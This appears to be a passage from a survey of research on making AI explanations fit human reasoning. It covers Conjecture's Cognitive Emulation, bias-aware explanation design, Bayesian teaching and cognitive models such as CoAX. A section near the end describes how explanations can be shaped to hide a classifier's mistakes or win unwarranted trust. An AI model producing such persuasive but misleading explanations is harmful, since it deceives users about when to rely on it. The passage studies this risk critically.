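### A test for human-like reasoning

A designer who follows this blueprint needs a way to check whether a program reasons as people do. In *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) propose a three-step test. In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Johnson-Laird and Ragni consider the Turing test obsolete because chatbots can pass it and, in the researchers' view, do not think.

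The first step is to give the program reasoning problems on which people depart from standard logic. For example:

- People accept the inference from "it is cold or cloudy" to "possibly it is cold", although standard logics of possibility do not.
- People reject the inference from "possibly it is hot" to "possibly it is hot or humid or both", although it is logically valid.
- People infer from "few customers ate steak or sole" that few customers ate steak. If "most" replaces "few", they reject the inference.

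If the program's answers differ significantly from people's, it fails. Otherwise, the second step is to ask the program about its own reasoning. A tester might ask whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that Ann is intelligent or rich, or both. If the program says no, as people do, the tester asks why. A human-like answer would be that nothing in the premise suggests that Ann might be rich.

The third step is to examine the program's source code for the parts found in programs that simulate human reasoning: an intuitive system for quick inferences, a deliberative system that can withdraw a conclusion when evidence refutes it, and a way for context and knowledge to change the meaning of words like "or". If the program relies on deep learning, Johnson-Laird and Ragni consider the result "equivocal" until another algorithm can explain how it reasons. Language models rely on deep learning, so they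 cannot yet pass the full test.

This standard is stricter than matching people's answers, because the machine must also reach them by a similar process. But the early steps have weaknesses. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between a program and people, and a language model trained on human writing might give a human-like explanation even if it didn't reach its answer that way.

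Johnson-Laird and Ragni offer their test as a replacement for the Turing test, and do not suggest that a program that passed would be safer or easier to predict. Their examples also show human reasoning that is sound rather than mistaken; they regard it as sensible, for instance, to reject the conclusion about Ann. A program could agree with people on all such problems and still get the king-and-ace problem right, so it would share some of people's reasoning habits but not their error on that problem.

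### Cognitive Emulation

The most ambitious version of the first view is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal by the London company Conjecture for AI systems that solve problems the way people do. A system built for chess, for example, would play well for the reasons a good human player does. Conjecture wants to copy the steps of human thought, not the brain's neurons. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out each step, as long as nothing unexpected happens underneath. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and it wants to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. The programming language Rust similarly makes programmers mark any code that lacks its usual protection against memory errors.

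When in doubt, such a system should "default to human-like failure modes rather than completely unpredictable behaviors". Conjecture favors this because people have long experience of where human reasoning works and where it goes wrong, and because laws and institutions already assume human abilities. It doesn't think that human reasoning is unusually reliable. As a test of success, it suggests that developers should be able to take any plan that relies on people and replace those people with emulations without drastically changing what happens.

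Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how developers would break a task into the steps a person might follow, train small models for specific steps, and present the whole process in language that users can read. A user who found a mistake could edit the step that caused it. If the wine classifier worked this way, one step might check for vinegar taint and another might weigh that taint against the alcohol. Someone who thought the classifier was too harsh on vinegary wines could change only the second step.

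By December 2024, the company had built some tools but not the full system. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) describe a platform called Tactics that lets a developer send a request to a language model in one line of code. They call CTAC, a programming language designed around such requests, "an early proof of concept". Cognitive Emulation is the last of five phases in their plan. They say they have done a fair amount of work on it, but they leave the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day". They do not report testing whether their systems fail as people do or whether users can predict them.

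Leahy and Alfour also give an example of why readable steps may not be enough. In a project called Voyager, the language model GPT-4 learned to play the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs, which later programs could reuse. Some had a clear purpose, such as crafting a chest, but others had names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which suggests that Voyager was collecting narrow variations instead of general skills. A person might understand any one of these programs and still struggle to predict what the whole collection would do.

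When Conjecture posted its proposal on the forum LessWrong, many readers wanted more detail. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". The later tools address part of this complaint because they let developers write readable programs that use language models. But developers can read only the request a program sends to the model, and how the model finds its answer is still Magic.

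Other commenters asked what would happen if someone ran many emulations at high speed. A thousand emulations, each running a thousand times as fast as a person, would do as much reasoning in an hour as a million people. Nobody could follow all of that reasoning, even if each step were easy to understand.

### Writing down a model before reasoning

A designer can also ask an existing language model to work more as people do. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, argue that language models often make bad plans because they start reasoning without a clear representation of the problem. In their method, the language model first lists the people and objects involved, the properties that can change, the available actions (with what each requires and changes), and the constraints on a solution. It is told not to propose a solution yet. Then it makes a plan using only what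 it has listed.

Kumar and Rana compared this with two common ways of prompting language models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step, and ReAct has it alternate between reasoning and taking actions. They tried all three on tasks such as scheduling medication, planning routes and solving logic puzzles, with several language models, and rated selected examples themselves:

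| Method | Broken constraints | Unstated assumptions | Clarity of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Medium | Frequent | Low |
| ReAct | Medium to low | Occasional | Medium |
| Model-first | Low | Rare | High |

These results are encouraging but weak. The researchers knew which method they hoped would win, chose the examples, and gave general ratings instead of counting errors. They also note that the method does not guarantee a correct plan, and that a mistake in the list will carry over into the plan.

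Kumar and Rana cite both classical AI planning and Johnson-Laird's work on mental models as inspirations. In classical planning, an engineer defines every object, action and constraint in a formal language before a program searches for a plan. Their method seems closer to classical planning than to Johnson-Laird's theory, which holds that people tend to build one small model at a time and leave out what is false. A complete list of constraints is designed to prevent such omissions. Like human reasoners, the method represents a situation before drawing conclusions from it, but it is otherwise more orderly than human-like. Kumar and Rana did not compare its answers or errors with people's.

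The list could still help a reader. Suppose a patient must take two medicines at least four hours apart, and the language model leaves this requirement out of its list. A nurse could notice the omission before reading the schedule, and might correct it by adding one line. The nurse would need to know whether the schedule really follows from the list, but not whether the language model reasons like a person.

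### Lost capability and opaque intuition

Human-like designs may perform worse than the alternatives. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn write in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures* that robotics researchers turned away from models of higher-level thought so that they could make robots do simple tasks reliably in the real world. A commenter on LessWrong said Conjecture's plan reminded them of the AI that researchers tried and failed to build before deep learning. Conjecture accepts that its path is slower. It gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess program that required much more specialised human work than AlphaZero and was far weaker.

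Conjecture replies that it wants to limit what its systems can do because it sees no safe way to build superhuman ones. That gives society a reason to prefer limited systems, but it won't persuade a user who needs the best available performance. A more practical reply is to copy human reasoning only where people need to follow the system's reasoning. In the hide-and-seek robot, a conventional system handled movement, while a cognitive model decided where to hide or look. This keeps most of the robot's capability, although its movement can still go wrong in unfamiliar ways.

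A deeper objection is that people don't understand much of their own thinking. One LessWrong commenter, a moderately good chess player, reported thinking only a few moves ahead and relying mostly on "an entirely opaque intuition" about which moves look promising. They felt that AlphaZero also combined opaque judgements with a search through possible moves. If so, a program could play chess well by reasoning as people do and still be no easier to understand. Conjecture itself acknowledges that much of human intuition counts as Magic.

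Another commenter replied that developers could inspect and edit every connection in an emulation, restore it to an earlier state, and run it through the same situation thousands of times. Nobody can do this with a brain, but developers can already do it with any neural network they own, and Conjecture complains that they still don't understand what they find. The reply is a reason to prefer software to brains, but not to prefer human-like software to other kinds.

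The argument from likeness suggests that opaque intuitions may not make a machine harder to predict, as long as the person predicting it has similar intuitions. People predict their friends without knowing how their friends' brains work. A chess player can guess that an opponent will miss a subtle trap because the player would probably have missed it too. But this works less well when the person or the machine knows much more than the other. As another commenter pointed out, someone who knew no classical mechanics could look into Einstein's mind and understand nothing.

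### Copying the format without the mistakes

A machine built to reason like a person might also make a person's mistakes. This can make the machine more predictable but its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a program uses mental models to answer the king-and-ace problem. It will choose the ace, as most people will correctly predict. They will also think the ace is the right answer, so they won't notice the mistake.

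Designers can avoid this by copying the format of human reasoning without its mistakes. The format includes representing possible situations in familiar terms and drawing conclusions from them. The mistakes come from leaving out what is false, stopping after the first model, or forgetting a step. Johnson-Laird's early program could already separate the format from the mistakes, since it could solve the same problem with either mental models or fully explicit ones. With fully explicit models, a program would list the only two possible hands, a king alone and a queen alone, and choose the king. A reader can check each hand on the list, even if they would have chosen the ace.

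This makes the program somewhat less predictable. Someone who finds the king-and-ace problem hard may expect the program to find it hard too, and check its answer carefully when there is no need. More seriously, the remaining mistakes will mostly come from parts of the program that don't resemble human reasoning, such as a language model misreading a statement, and people can't anticipate those by assuming the program reasons as they do. But making the program choose the ace would not prevent those mistakes, and would add a wrong answer that most readers would accept.

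A stronger case for copying human mistakes is that it helps a machine predict people, but a machine can model a mistake without making it. The robot that listened to stories had to model forgetting to identify when someone needed a reminder, but it did not have to forget anything itself. On patrol, the robot could simulate a person who had missed the change of orders because it still had the correct orders in memory.

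## Second view: shape explanations to the errors of their readers

Supporters of the second view think the machine can work however its builders like, even in ways unlike human thinking, as long as what it shows people allows for how they reason. The wine classifier could remain a neural network. Its designer would work out what readers are likely to conclude from the display, find which of those conclusions would be wrong, and change the display.

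### From an error to a design feature

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, set out a framework for doing this. They complain that developers choose explanations because a popular technique produces them, with little reason to think that they will help anyone. Their framework has four parts:

- how people should reason, for example by looking for evidence against a hypothesis
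- how people actually reason, including their errors
- the kinds of explanation that AI systems can generate
- ways to use those explanations to support good reasoning or offset errors

A designer starts with what users are trying to work out and which errors they tend to make, then follows the links to a suitable explanation.

Wang and colleagues use examples from medicine to illustrate errors such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Expert doctors tend to start from findings, such as vital signs and test results, and work towards a diagnosis. Novices more often choose a diagnosis first and then look for findings that match it. An AI system that opens with a diagnosis encourages even experts to work like novices. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the findings, and how much each one counted, before the diagnosis. Many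 systems instead give the prediction and its confidence first and show the details only on request.

Another error is availability bias, in which people think memorable events are more common than they are. A doctor who has just treated a dramatic case of a rare disease may suspect it too readily in the next patient. The framework's remedy is to show how common each diagnosis was among the patients in the training data. This differs from showing the system's confidence. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a rare disease, and a symptom appears in 9 of those 10 and in 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 patients with the symptom, about 8%, have the disease. A doctor who sees only "8%" may think the system has missed something. If the display also shows that 1% of all patients have the disease, the doctor can see why the figure is low and that the symptom makes the disease about eight times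 as likely.

To try out the framework, Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic tool for intensive care. They trained a program on hospital records to diagnose patients from 17 vital signs recorded in their first 24 hours. The screen showed the vital signs over time, the estimated risk of each disease, the contribution of each vital sign, and rules for what would change the prediction. Fourteen clinicians from one hospital each used it to diagnose one or two real cases while thinking aloud.

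Most of the clinicians avoided looking at the AI's diagnosis until they had formed their own. The exception was a clinician who had seen the system get his first case right. He started his second case with the AI's predictions and went wrong. Another clinician used the prevalence figures to decide which diagnosis to rule out first. Clinicians wanted these figures for patients like the one they were assessing, not just for everyone. Some problems were unrelated to the biases the tool was meant to offset. For example, one clinician found it contradictory that the two blood pressure readings moved the predicted risk of a heart attack in opposite directions.

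The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool reduced errors. It does show a difficulty with the remedy for confirmation bias. The clinicians could look at the screen in any order. Most already knew not to start with the AI's answer, and the one who needed the recommended order did not follow it.

### Explaining what would have changed the outcome

Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who has worked with Johnson-Laird on mental models, has helped test whether causal or counterfactual explanations suit human reasoning better. A causal explanation might say that John is over the alcohol limit for driving because he drank five units. A counterfactual explanation might say that if he had drunk three, he would have been under it. People can understand the causal explanation by thinking of one possibility, but the counterfactual makes them think of two. In eye-tracking studies, people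 look at a single picture when they hear a causal statement and at several when they hear a counterfactual. Since people often stop after building one mental model, a counterfactual might prompt them to build the second.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full. Participants predicted the app's output for 40 cases, and after each they saw the right answer with a counterfactual explanation, a causal one, or just a statement of the outcome. They then predicted 40 new cases without feedback. The table shows average accuracy over both phases and scores on satisfaction and trust questionnaires.

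| Explanation | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations made people slightly more accurate than no explanation did, but not reliably more accurate than causal explanations did. People still found them clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations. The group given counterfactual explanations scored highest, as the theory predicted, but all three groups were closer to chance than to perfect accuracy.

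The type of feature mattered more. Whichever explanation they saw, people got better with practice at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues suspect that people struggle when a feature can take many values. All five of the wine classifier's measurements can, so its designer might replace "9.5% alcohol" with "low alcohol". Readers would probably find that easier, but they could no longer tell how much more alcohol it would take to change the rating.

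### Rules that sound convincing

Some AI systems produce rules, such as "if a film came out in 2006 and is in English, then its rating is good". Developers often assume that people will understand such rules, especially short ones. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists 20 biases that could interfere with this understanding. For example, people pay too little attention to sample size. If one rule is right about 80% of the films it covers, and another is right about 90% but rests on a tenth as much data, people tend to overrate the second. The review suggests replacing percentages with counts, such as "80 out of 100 films", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts. It draws on general psychology and includes no experiments on rules.

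For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, while the long rule used four properties of its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Workers tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, but length made no difference for rules about films and traffic accidents.

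Part of the reason may be how people read the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites two groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If people read a rule this way, each extra condition seems to make it cover more cases, when it can only cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with workers who had first passed a test on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities. For mushrooms, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.37 to 0.28. But far more people failed this entry test than the original one (44% compared with 13% for mushrooms), so the workers who remained may just have been more careful.

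In another experiment, the researchers told workers how accurate each film rule was and how many films it covered. Accuracy affected which rules the workers preferred, but the number of films did not. The display already showed counts, such as 518 correct predictions out of 995 films, next to the percentage. Counts may help people with other kinds of problem, but here they were not enough to make the workers consider sample size.

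### Teaching people not to project

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tried to reduce projection, in which people expect a machine to judge as they would. In Bayesian teaching, a program chooses examples by simulating what a learner would conclude from them. The probability that it chooses a set of examples τ is

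*P*(τ) ∝ *f*(*y* | *d*, τ)

Here *d* is the image the AI classified, *y* is the label it gave, and *f* is the probability that the simulated learner would give the same label after seeing the examples. The higher *f* is for a set of examples, the more likely the program is to choose that set.

Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a weathervane and the AI labels it "flagpole". The program chooses two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that make the simulated learner likely to label the photograph "flagpole" too. It can also treat each pixel as a small example to produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the photograph the AI relied on. The map shows that the AI relied more on the weathervane than on the building. A person who sees the map might realise that the AI has made a mistake.

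Participants each saw about 150 images and guessed which of two labels the AI had given. The AI was wrong on two-thirds of these images. The table compares people who saw only the image with people who also saw examples and maps, and adds three imaginary participants for reference.

| Participant | Correct guesses when the AI was right | Correct guesses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
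| Always knows the true label and expects the AI to give it | 100% | 0% |
| Predicts the AI perfectly | 100% | 100% |
| Real people, image only | 85% | 33% |
| Real people, with examples and maps | 79% | 44% |

Without help, people came closest to the second imaginary participant. They were also worse at predicting the AI's mistakes when they knew the categories well, as one would expect if they assumed that what was easy for them was easy for the AI. The explanations reduced this effect and raised overall accuracy from 50% to 55%.

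But this gain depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people performed at the same rates with an AI that was right 79% of the time, like the wine classifier, the explanations would lower their overall accuracy from about 74% to 72%. The explanations would raise it only if the AI was wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still be worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from modelling the learner. People did better with examples chosen to be helpful than with random ones, but only when the AI was right. Only the maps helped people predict its mistakes, and Yang and colleagues point out that their method for making them is mathematically the same as an existing feature attribution method. A designer could therefore have produced the maps without thinking about the reader.

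### Newer tests

Few researchers have tested explanations against a bias they named beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that few studies have even directly examined how specific human biases affect decisions made with AI. Researchers have proposed many remedies, though. Those listed in *Confirmation bias* (2025) include giving arguments for alternative answers, showing estimates of uncertainty, and delaying the system's prediction.

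One large experiment comes close to testing this view directly. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that recommends exercises. One part chooses an exercise, and another predicts which one a typical person would choose. The explanation covers only the differences between the two. If a person would probably choose running and the system recommends swimming, the explanation covers why swimming is better and leaves out any advantages they share.

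The researchers divided 628 people among five versions of the task. People who saw these explanations became better at choosing exercises on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is good evidence that an explanation can teach more by addressing what people are likely to think. But when the researchers replaced the predicted human choice with a random one, people learned only slightly less, and the difference was marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from comparing two options. Asking people for their own choice first worked about as well as predicting it, although the people who were asked felt less competent and independent.

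Other experiments suggest that designers should check whether a bias matters before they design against it. Pesenti and Tentori (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, studied a method in which people correct an AI by correcting its explanations. Earlier researchers had worried that the order of the items would affect people's trust and the quality of their corrections. In two studies with 713 people, order had only small and inconsistent effects. Sometimes the best remedy may be more time to decide rather than an explanation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10.

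### When more explanation makes prediction worse

Readers have limited working memory, so even accurate explanations can hinder them. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) asked 124 people with no training in AI to watch a program play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, the program's tank had to attack one of the objects on the map, and participants predicted which one before seeing what it did. Some participants saw saliency maps of what had influenced the program's choice, some saw bars showing the points it predicted for each option, some saw both, and some saw neither.

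At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. But at three of the 14 points, the people who had seen both made the worst predictions of any group, and those who had seen neither made the best. At one of these points, the program attacked the enemy with the least health. One participant who had seen no explanations predicted that target because it had the least health. Another, who had seen both kinds, tried to account for the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and how much health they had, and chose the wrong target.

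Anderson and colleagues think these participants had too much information to process. Explanations did help at other points. Many people were surprised that the program mostly ignored enemy tanks, and those who had seen the bars predicted this behavior better. The researchers suggest letting people ask for explanations when they want them. That would reduce the load but also let a user go straight to the AI's answer, as the clinician did on his second case.

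### Using the same knowledge to persuade

Anyone who knows what errors readers make can use that knowledge to win their agreement. Bayesian teaching finds examples that lead a learner to any chosen label. Yang and colleagues chose the label the AI had given. A company that wanted its classifier to look reliable could instead choose the correct label and show customers the examples that best hid the classifier's mistakes.

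Fürnkranz and colleagues' results suggest that very short rules may not be the best choice if developers want users to accept them. A developer could take this as a reason to add conditions to a rule until people found it convincing, even if the conditions made it no more accurate. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that a person can find a rule plausible and still misunderstand it.

This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer tries several explanations and keeps the one users rate highest. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, that developer would have chosen counterfactual explanations, which users rated much higher than causal ones, although neither kind reliably helped people predict the app's behavior better than the other. Over many rounds, the developer might end up with explanations that people like but learn little from.

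*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) suggests that the danger is real. In its experiment, more than 200 people saw right answers from an AI with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with explanations written to be convincing, and they reported nearly the same trust in both. Most said they based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system.

Defenders of the second view reply that people have always been able to persuade without a theory of reasoning, so ignoring the theory would mainly hold back designers who want to help. This is only partly convincing, because Fan and colleagues drew on psychological research to write their misleading explanations. Defenders also argue that no display is neutral, because a diagnostic tool has to show something first, and that choice will affect its users whether or not the designer has thought about it.

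Designers can also aim to help people predict the AI's mistakes as well as its successes, which a persuader would not want. Yang and colleagues had this aim, and their explanations made people less willing to assume that the AI was right. A company would find it hard to sell a bad classifier this way. But readers usually can't tell from an explanation what its designer was aiming for, so somebody has to measure how the explanation affects them.

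### Telling understanding from conviction

Fürnkranz and colleagues define two properties that a designer could measure separately. One model is more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it, and more comprehensible if they make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are closer to measures of plausibility. If a new explanation raises those ratings but people make as many mistakes as before, it is more plausible but no more comprehensible.

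People who know the subject can still score well on a prediction test without understanding the AI, by trusting it if it is usually right or doubting it if it is usually wrong. The remedy, as with Hase and Bansal's balanced test cases, is to give equal weight to the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

By this measure, Yang and colleagues' explanations helped less than they first appear to. People who saw only the image would average about 59%, and people who saw examples and maps about 61%. The explanations made people more doubtful of the AI in general, but only slightly better at telling when it would be wrong.

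Researchers can apply a similar check to decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants assessed tissue samples first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers counted how often participants gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. A persuasive explanation should make this mistake more common. A person who ignored the AI completely would never make it, so researchers should also count how often people give up a wrong judgement for the AI's correct one.

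Buçinca and colleagues' test is harder to pass with an explanation that is merely persuasive, because people had to make good decisions without the AI's help. It measures whether people learned something about exercise from an explanation, but not whether they could predict what the system would recommend next.

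## Computer models that predict how an explanation will be read

Testing every version of an explanation on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have built simulated readers, computer programs that predict what people will conclude from an explanation. A designer could try many versions on the program and test only the most promising ones on people. The program has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct conclusions, because otherwise it would not identify explanations that confuse people.

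### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, start from people's tendency to project their own judgements onto an AI. They propose that people compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer. The closer the match for an answer, the more strongly people believe that the AI gave it.

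The theory combines these steps using Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ *p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) *P*(*c′* | *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *c* is a label the AI might have given it, and *e* is the explanation, in this case a saliency map. *P*(*c* | *x*) is how likely the person thinks the label is before seeing the map. *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) is higher the more the map resembles the one the person would have drawn for that label. The sum covers all the labels under consideration (*c′*), so the probabilities add up to one.

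To measure the resemblance, the program compares the AI's map with maps that people drew. The similarity, *sim*, is 1 if the two maps highlight the same areas to the same degree and 0 if they do not overlap at all. Then:

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − *sim*)]

The parameter λ controls how quickly the value falls as the maps become less alike, and it is the only one the researchers fitted to their data. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the more two things differ, the less people apply what they know about one to the other.

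Take the photograph of a barn with a weathervane that the AI labels "flagpole". Suppose a person at first thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI said "barn" and a 30% chance that it said "flagpole". The map highlights the weathervane, so its similarity is only 0.3 to the map people would draw for "barn", but 0.8 to the one they would draw for "flagpole". If λ is 4, the exponential is about 0.06 for "barn" and 0.45 for "flagpole" (the λ in front cancels out). The probability of "flagpole" is then 0.3 × 0.45 ÷ (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.06), or about 76%, so the person now thinks the AI probably said "flagpole".

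Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 30 that the AI had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. To find out what people expect without an explanation, they asked 41 participants to guess which of two labels the AI had given each image. Another 137 people marked the parts of the images that mattered for one label or the other. The program used these guesses and drawings to predict the answers of 46 new participants, who saw the AI's maps. The table shows how often each group guessed the AI's label.

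| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without maps | 86% | 33% |
| People with maps | 83% | 47% |
| Program's prediction for people with maps | 84% | 45% |

The program had no information about which images the AI had got wrong, yet it predicted that the maps would help mainly on those images. Across the 89 images, people's accuracy correlated with the program's predictions at 0.86. The researchers had preregistered their main tests, but not this one.

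Part of that impressive correlation comes from using real people's guesses as a starting point, since an image that is hard without a map is often still hard with one. A version of the program that used only those guesses and ignored the maps predicted people's answers significantly less well, so comparing the maps helped. But Yang and colleagues give no correlation for that version, so we can't tell how much the comparison added to the 0.86. The predictions also got worse when the researchers measured similarity pixel by pixel, and when they used a formula in which a closer match did not always count for more. These results are some evidence for the psychology behind the original formula.

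A designer would particularly want to catch bad explanations. On 33 of the 89 images, people guessed the AI's label less often with the map than without it. However, the program needed guesses and drawings from 178 people, while the researchers needed only 46 people to find out directly how the maps were read. For a single set of maps, it would be easier to just ask people. The program could save effort for a designer who wanted to compare many sets of maps for the same images and labels, because the designer would only need to collect the drawings once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a computer might one day generate approximate drawings.

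### Remembering similar cases

People who use the wine classifier see a few numbers, not a picture they can compare with their own. They gradually learn from earlier wines what the classifier tends to do. Rawshan and colleagues designed CoAX, a cognitive model, to imitate this learning.

They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's ratings. Each student tried two of three displays. The first showed only the measurements. The second added feature attributions, drawn as bars with a different colour for each type. The third instead added importance scores, which showed how strongly measurements supported the rating but not which type they supported. These scores left out anything that counted against the rating.

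The students used four strategies:

- Those who saw only the measurements picked a few that seemed to matter, ignored the rest, and tried to remember similar wines.
- Some who saw importance scores also looked for similar wines, but compared whichever measurements had the highest scores for the wine in front of them.
- Others worked out which type each measurement favoured and added up the scores on each side. Everyone who saw attributions did this, since the colours already showed the direction.
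- A few looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the measurements. One student decided that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol.

The last strategy is a mistake because a measurement's importance depends on its value. Some students also became confused by the explanation and gave up on it. One had relied on the importance scores at first but found that they led to wrong answers.

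To turn these strategies into a program, Rawshan and colleagues used instance-based learning, a theory in which people make decisions by recalling similar cases from experience. Each remembered case gets a weight:

*S* = exp(−α*d* + *A*), where *A* = −*r* ln *t*

The distance *d* is how much the remembered case differs from the new one, and the sensitivity α is how much that difference matters. The memory's activation *A* falls as its age *t* increases, at a rate set by the decay *r*. The probability that a person will answer "Type 1" is the total weight of the remembered Type 1 cases divided by the total weight of all remembered cases.

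Suppose someone remembers just two wines, with a sensitivity of 5 and a decay of 0.5:

| | First wine | Second wine |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's rating | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Distance from the new wine | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Age of the memory | 1 | 4 |
| Activation | −0.5 × ln 1 = 0 | −0.5 × ln 4 = −0.693 |
| Weight | exp(−0.5) = 0.607 | exp(−1.5 − 0.693) = 0.112 |

The probability of answering "Type 1" is 0.607 ÷ (0.607 + 0.112), or about 84%. If the two memories were equally recent, it would be only 73%, so this person is more confident because their memory of the other wine has faded. CoAX also drops a case when its activation falls below a threshold. With a threshold of −1.5, a case is dropped at an age of about 20.

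The program uses these memories differently for each strategy. For students who looked for similar wines, it calculates distance using only the measurements they paid attention to. For those who added up importance scores, it uses the remembered cases to estimate which type each measurement supports.

### How well CoAX matches people

Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger study with 335 people, using data on wine, forests and personal income. Each participant learned from 10 cases with feedback and then predicted the classifier's output for 36 more, half of them with any explanation hidden. They then did the same again with new cases. The researchers gave CoAX the same mix of strategies as the participants and compared its accuracy with theirs. These are the results for wine:

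| Display while learning | Display during the test | People | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Attributions | 84% | 81% |
| Attributions | Measurements only | 67% | 68% |
| Importance scores | Importance scores | 65% | 66% |
| Importance scores | Measurements only | 69% | 69% |
| Measurements only | Measurements only | 61% | 65% |

The high score for attributions is weak evidence of understanding, because people can roughly get the classifier's answer by adding up the bars. Hase and Bansal tried to prevent this kind of leak in their own tests. Hiding the bars tests understanding better. On the forest data, people who had learned with attributions scored 95% with the bars and 57% without them, while those who had never seen an explanation scored 58%.

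CoAX reproduces this pattern well, but a simpler program might too. Rawshan and colleagues compared it with three standard machine-learning methods on two measures. The first, negative log-likelihood, is lower when a program gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. Tossing a coin would score 0.69. CoAX had the lowest score with every display. With attributions, for example, it scored 0.31, while the best alternative, a small neural network, scored 0.43.

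The second measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for each setting that researchers can adjust, because a program with more settings can fit almost anything. Lower scores are again better. CoAX still came out slightly ahead with importance scores and with measurements alone. With attributions, it scored 25.7, behind both the neural network (21.3) and a method that copies the most similar past cases (22.3), though the paper's table still marks CoAX as the best fit. For both measures, the researchers scored CoAX on the same answers they had used to choose its strategy and settings for each person, so designers can't tell from these results how well it would predict someone new.

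CoAX is more useful for suggesting why an explanation fails. In 22–35% of sessions where people saw importance scores, depending on the data, the strategy that best fitted their answers ignored the scores. A designer could not tell from accuracy alone whether people had misread the scores or never used them, and the two problems need different remedies. But the researchers inferred the strategies from people's answers rather than asking them, so these percentages could change if people were using a strategy that CoAX lacks. For about 14% of participants, none of the strategies fitted their answers better than random guessing.

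Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to run experiments that nobody had tried on people, giving simulated participants between one and nine measurements. CoAX predicted that extra measurements would make the wine classifier harder to predict without an explanation, but easier with attributions. Rawshan and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, and designers have reason to be careful with it, because people with the most information sometimes made the worst predictions in the tank game that Anderson and colleagues studied.

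### Choosing between accuracy and speed

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan and colleagues asked how people choose a strategy. They compared two common kinds of explanation. A weights explanation gives a number to multiply each of a wine's measurements by, and the sign of the sum gives the rating. A rules explanation is a tree of questions, such as whether the alcohol is above 11%, and each answer leads to another question or to a rating. Both explanations stay the same for every wine, so people can try to memorise them.

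The researchers watched 24 students use these explanations and found seven strategies. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, rounding the numbers and skipping small ones. Others avoided multiplying and went by a general impression, such as "high alcohol means Type 2". With rules, students followed the tree from the top. The other four strategies were for counterfactual simulation, in which students had to change one measurement just enough to change the rating. They could work backwards from the total by arithmetic or by impression, or move a measurement past a threshold in the tree. Some just repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new wine.

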